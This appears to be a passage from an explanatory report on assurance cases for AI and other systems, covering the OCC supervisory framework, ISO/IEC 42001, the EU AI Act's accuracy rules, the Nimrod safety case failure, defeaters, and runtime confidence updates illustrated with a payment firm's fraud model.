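On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

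According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent can do, and reassess its risks, before deployment and after each material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For more consequential systems, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. These are considerations for examiners, not new requirements for banks, but a bank with a current assurance case would be ready to address most of them.

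### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified firm must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the example firm has a process for reviewing its fraud model, but it does not show how much fraud the model catches or how quickly the automatic stop works.

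Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may require backups or fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so the provider still needs to justify the level it chose.

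| | Applies to | Binding | When to renew the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Banks' statistical models and other non-generative, non-agentic AI | No | Depends on the model and its changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Only if a contract or customer requires it | At regular audits |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Throughout the system's life, with a new assessment after a substantial modification |

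Under the Act, a change to a learning system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment. The example firm could write its own list of events the same way, deciding in advance that a retrained model with the same features needs only the standard tests.

### The Nimrod and the search for confirming evidence

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to run, so they may look only for evidence that supports the claim. In the best-known example, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, an assurance case about safety, had been completed more than a year earlier.

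*The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 but missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, attributes this to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later described a culture of "paper safety". Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised safety cases that were too long, used obscure language, had too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and sat on a shelf. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

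One way to counter this bias is to look for objections while building the safety argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late. It recommends recording every "defeater", a reason the argument might fail, along with its answer. Reviewers can also write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false.

The example firm's case has a serious defeater. If thieves found a way past the model and doubled the fraud it missed, as in the earlier example, neither the declined payments nor the calls would show the change. The firm would lose about $7.8 million before the first fraud reports arrived. It would lose this money whether or not new fraud counts as a fault in the model, so it should state this figure beside the $1.2 million.

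*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that developers make the strongest argument they can and that others try to defeat it. This is similar to the "effective challenge" in SR 26-2, and it suits a company where the people who built the model also want to release it. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can be superficial or suffer from confirmation bias, and that some organisations do only one round. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to examine whether language models can help find defeaters. A language model could suggest objections the staff had missed, though a person would still have to judge which ones matter.

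The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also suggested that companies favour safety cases for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replied that safety cases are neither cheap nor easy and make companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks. Leveson could be right about some companies and Wilkinson about others.

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Sujan et al. (2016) found that several industries accept them as a way to demonstrate good risk management, but also reported criticism that they encourage a "tick-box" approach. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of assurance cases poor. The main study they discuss relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ. A direct comparison is unlikely because someone would have to pay to build the same system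 twice, with and without a safety case.

Habli and colleagues add that the evidence for most safety methods is also weak, and that this does not show the methods fail. It is useful to compare a safety case with other uses of the same effort, such as following detailed standards for one industry. For the example firm, a short safety case would take a few days of work and would show that slow faults are its most expensive. A 300-page case that nobody reads would be harder to justify than drills at the same cost.

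### Cases that change with live data

Researchers have recently tried to keep the safety argument up to date while the system runs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (November 2026), a review, describes work that connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can trigger the collection of new evidence and another safety evaluation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that earlier methods for updating assurance cases generally made little use of proofs from the design stage, and proposes linking those proofs to live monitoring and later changes.

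*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses measurements from the running system to update the confidence in each claim. Subjective logic describes confidence with three numbers that add up to 1. In its usual form, after r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

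If the example firm's automatic stop had worked in all 12 of its drills, belief would be 0.86, disbelief zero and uncertainty 0.14. If it failed the next drill, belief would fall only to 0.80. The separate figure for uncertainty is useful because it distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. But after a failed drill, the firm should find out why the automatic stop failed before it continues running the system, even though belief is still 0.80.

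*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most live monitors report only whether the system has broken a constraint, not how likely a failure is, and that they usually ignore how often different conditions occur. At the example firm, one such condition is the share of payments made with foreign cards. The paper tested its method in a simulation of a system that detects construction cones.

Most of this research concerns vehicles, robots and other machines, whose sensors can often reveal a problem immediately. A payment company's most important evidence arrives weeks late, so an automatic update could show high confidence in a model that had already begun to miss fraud. The company can use live data to suspend an approval automatically, but a person should decide whether to restore or extend it.
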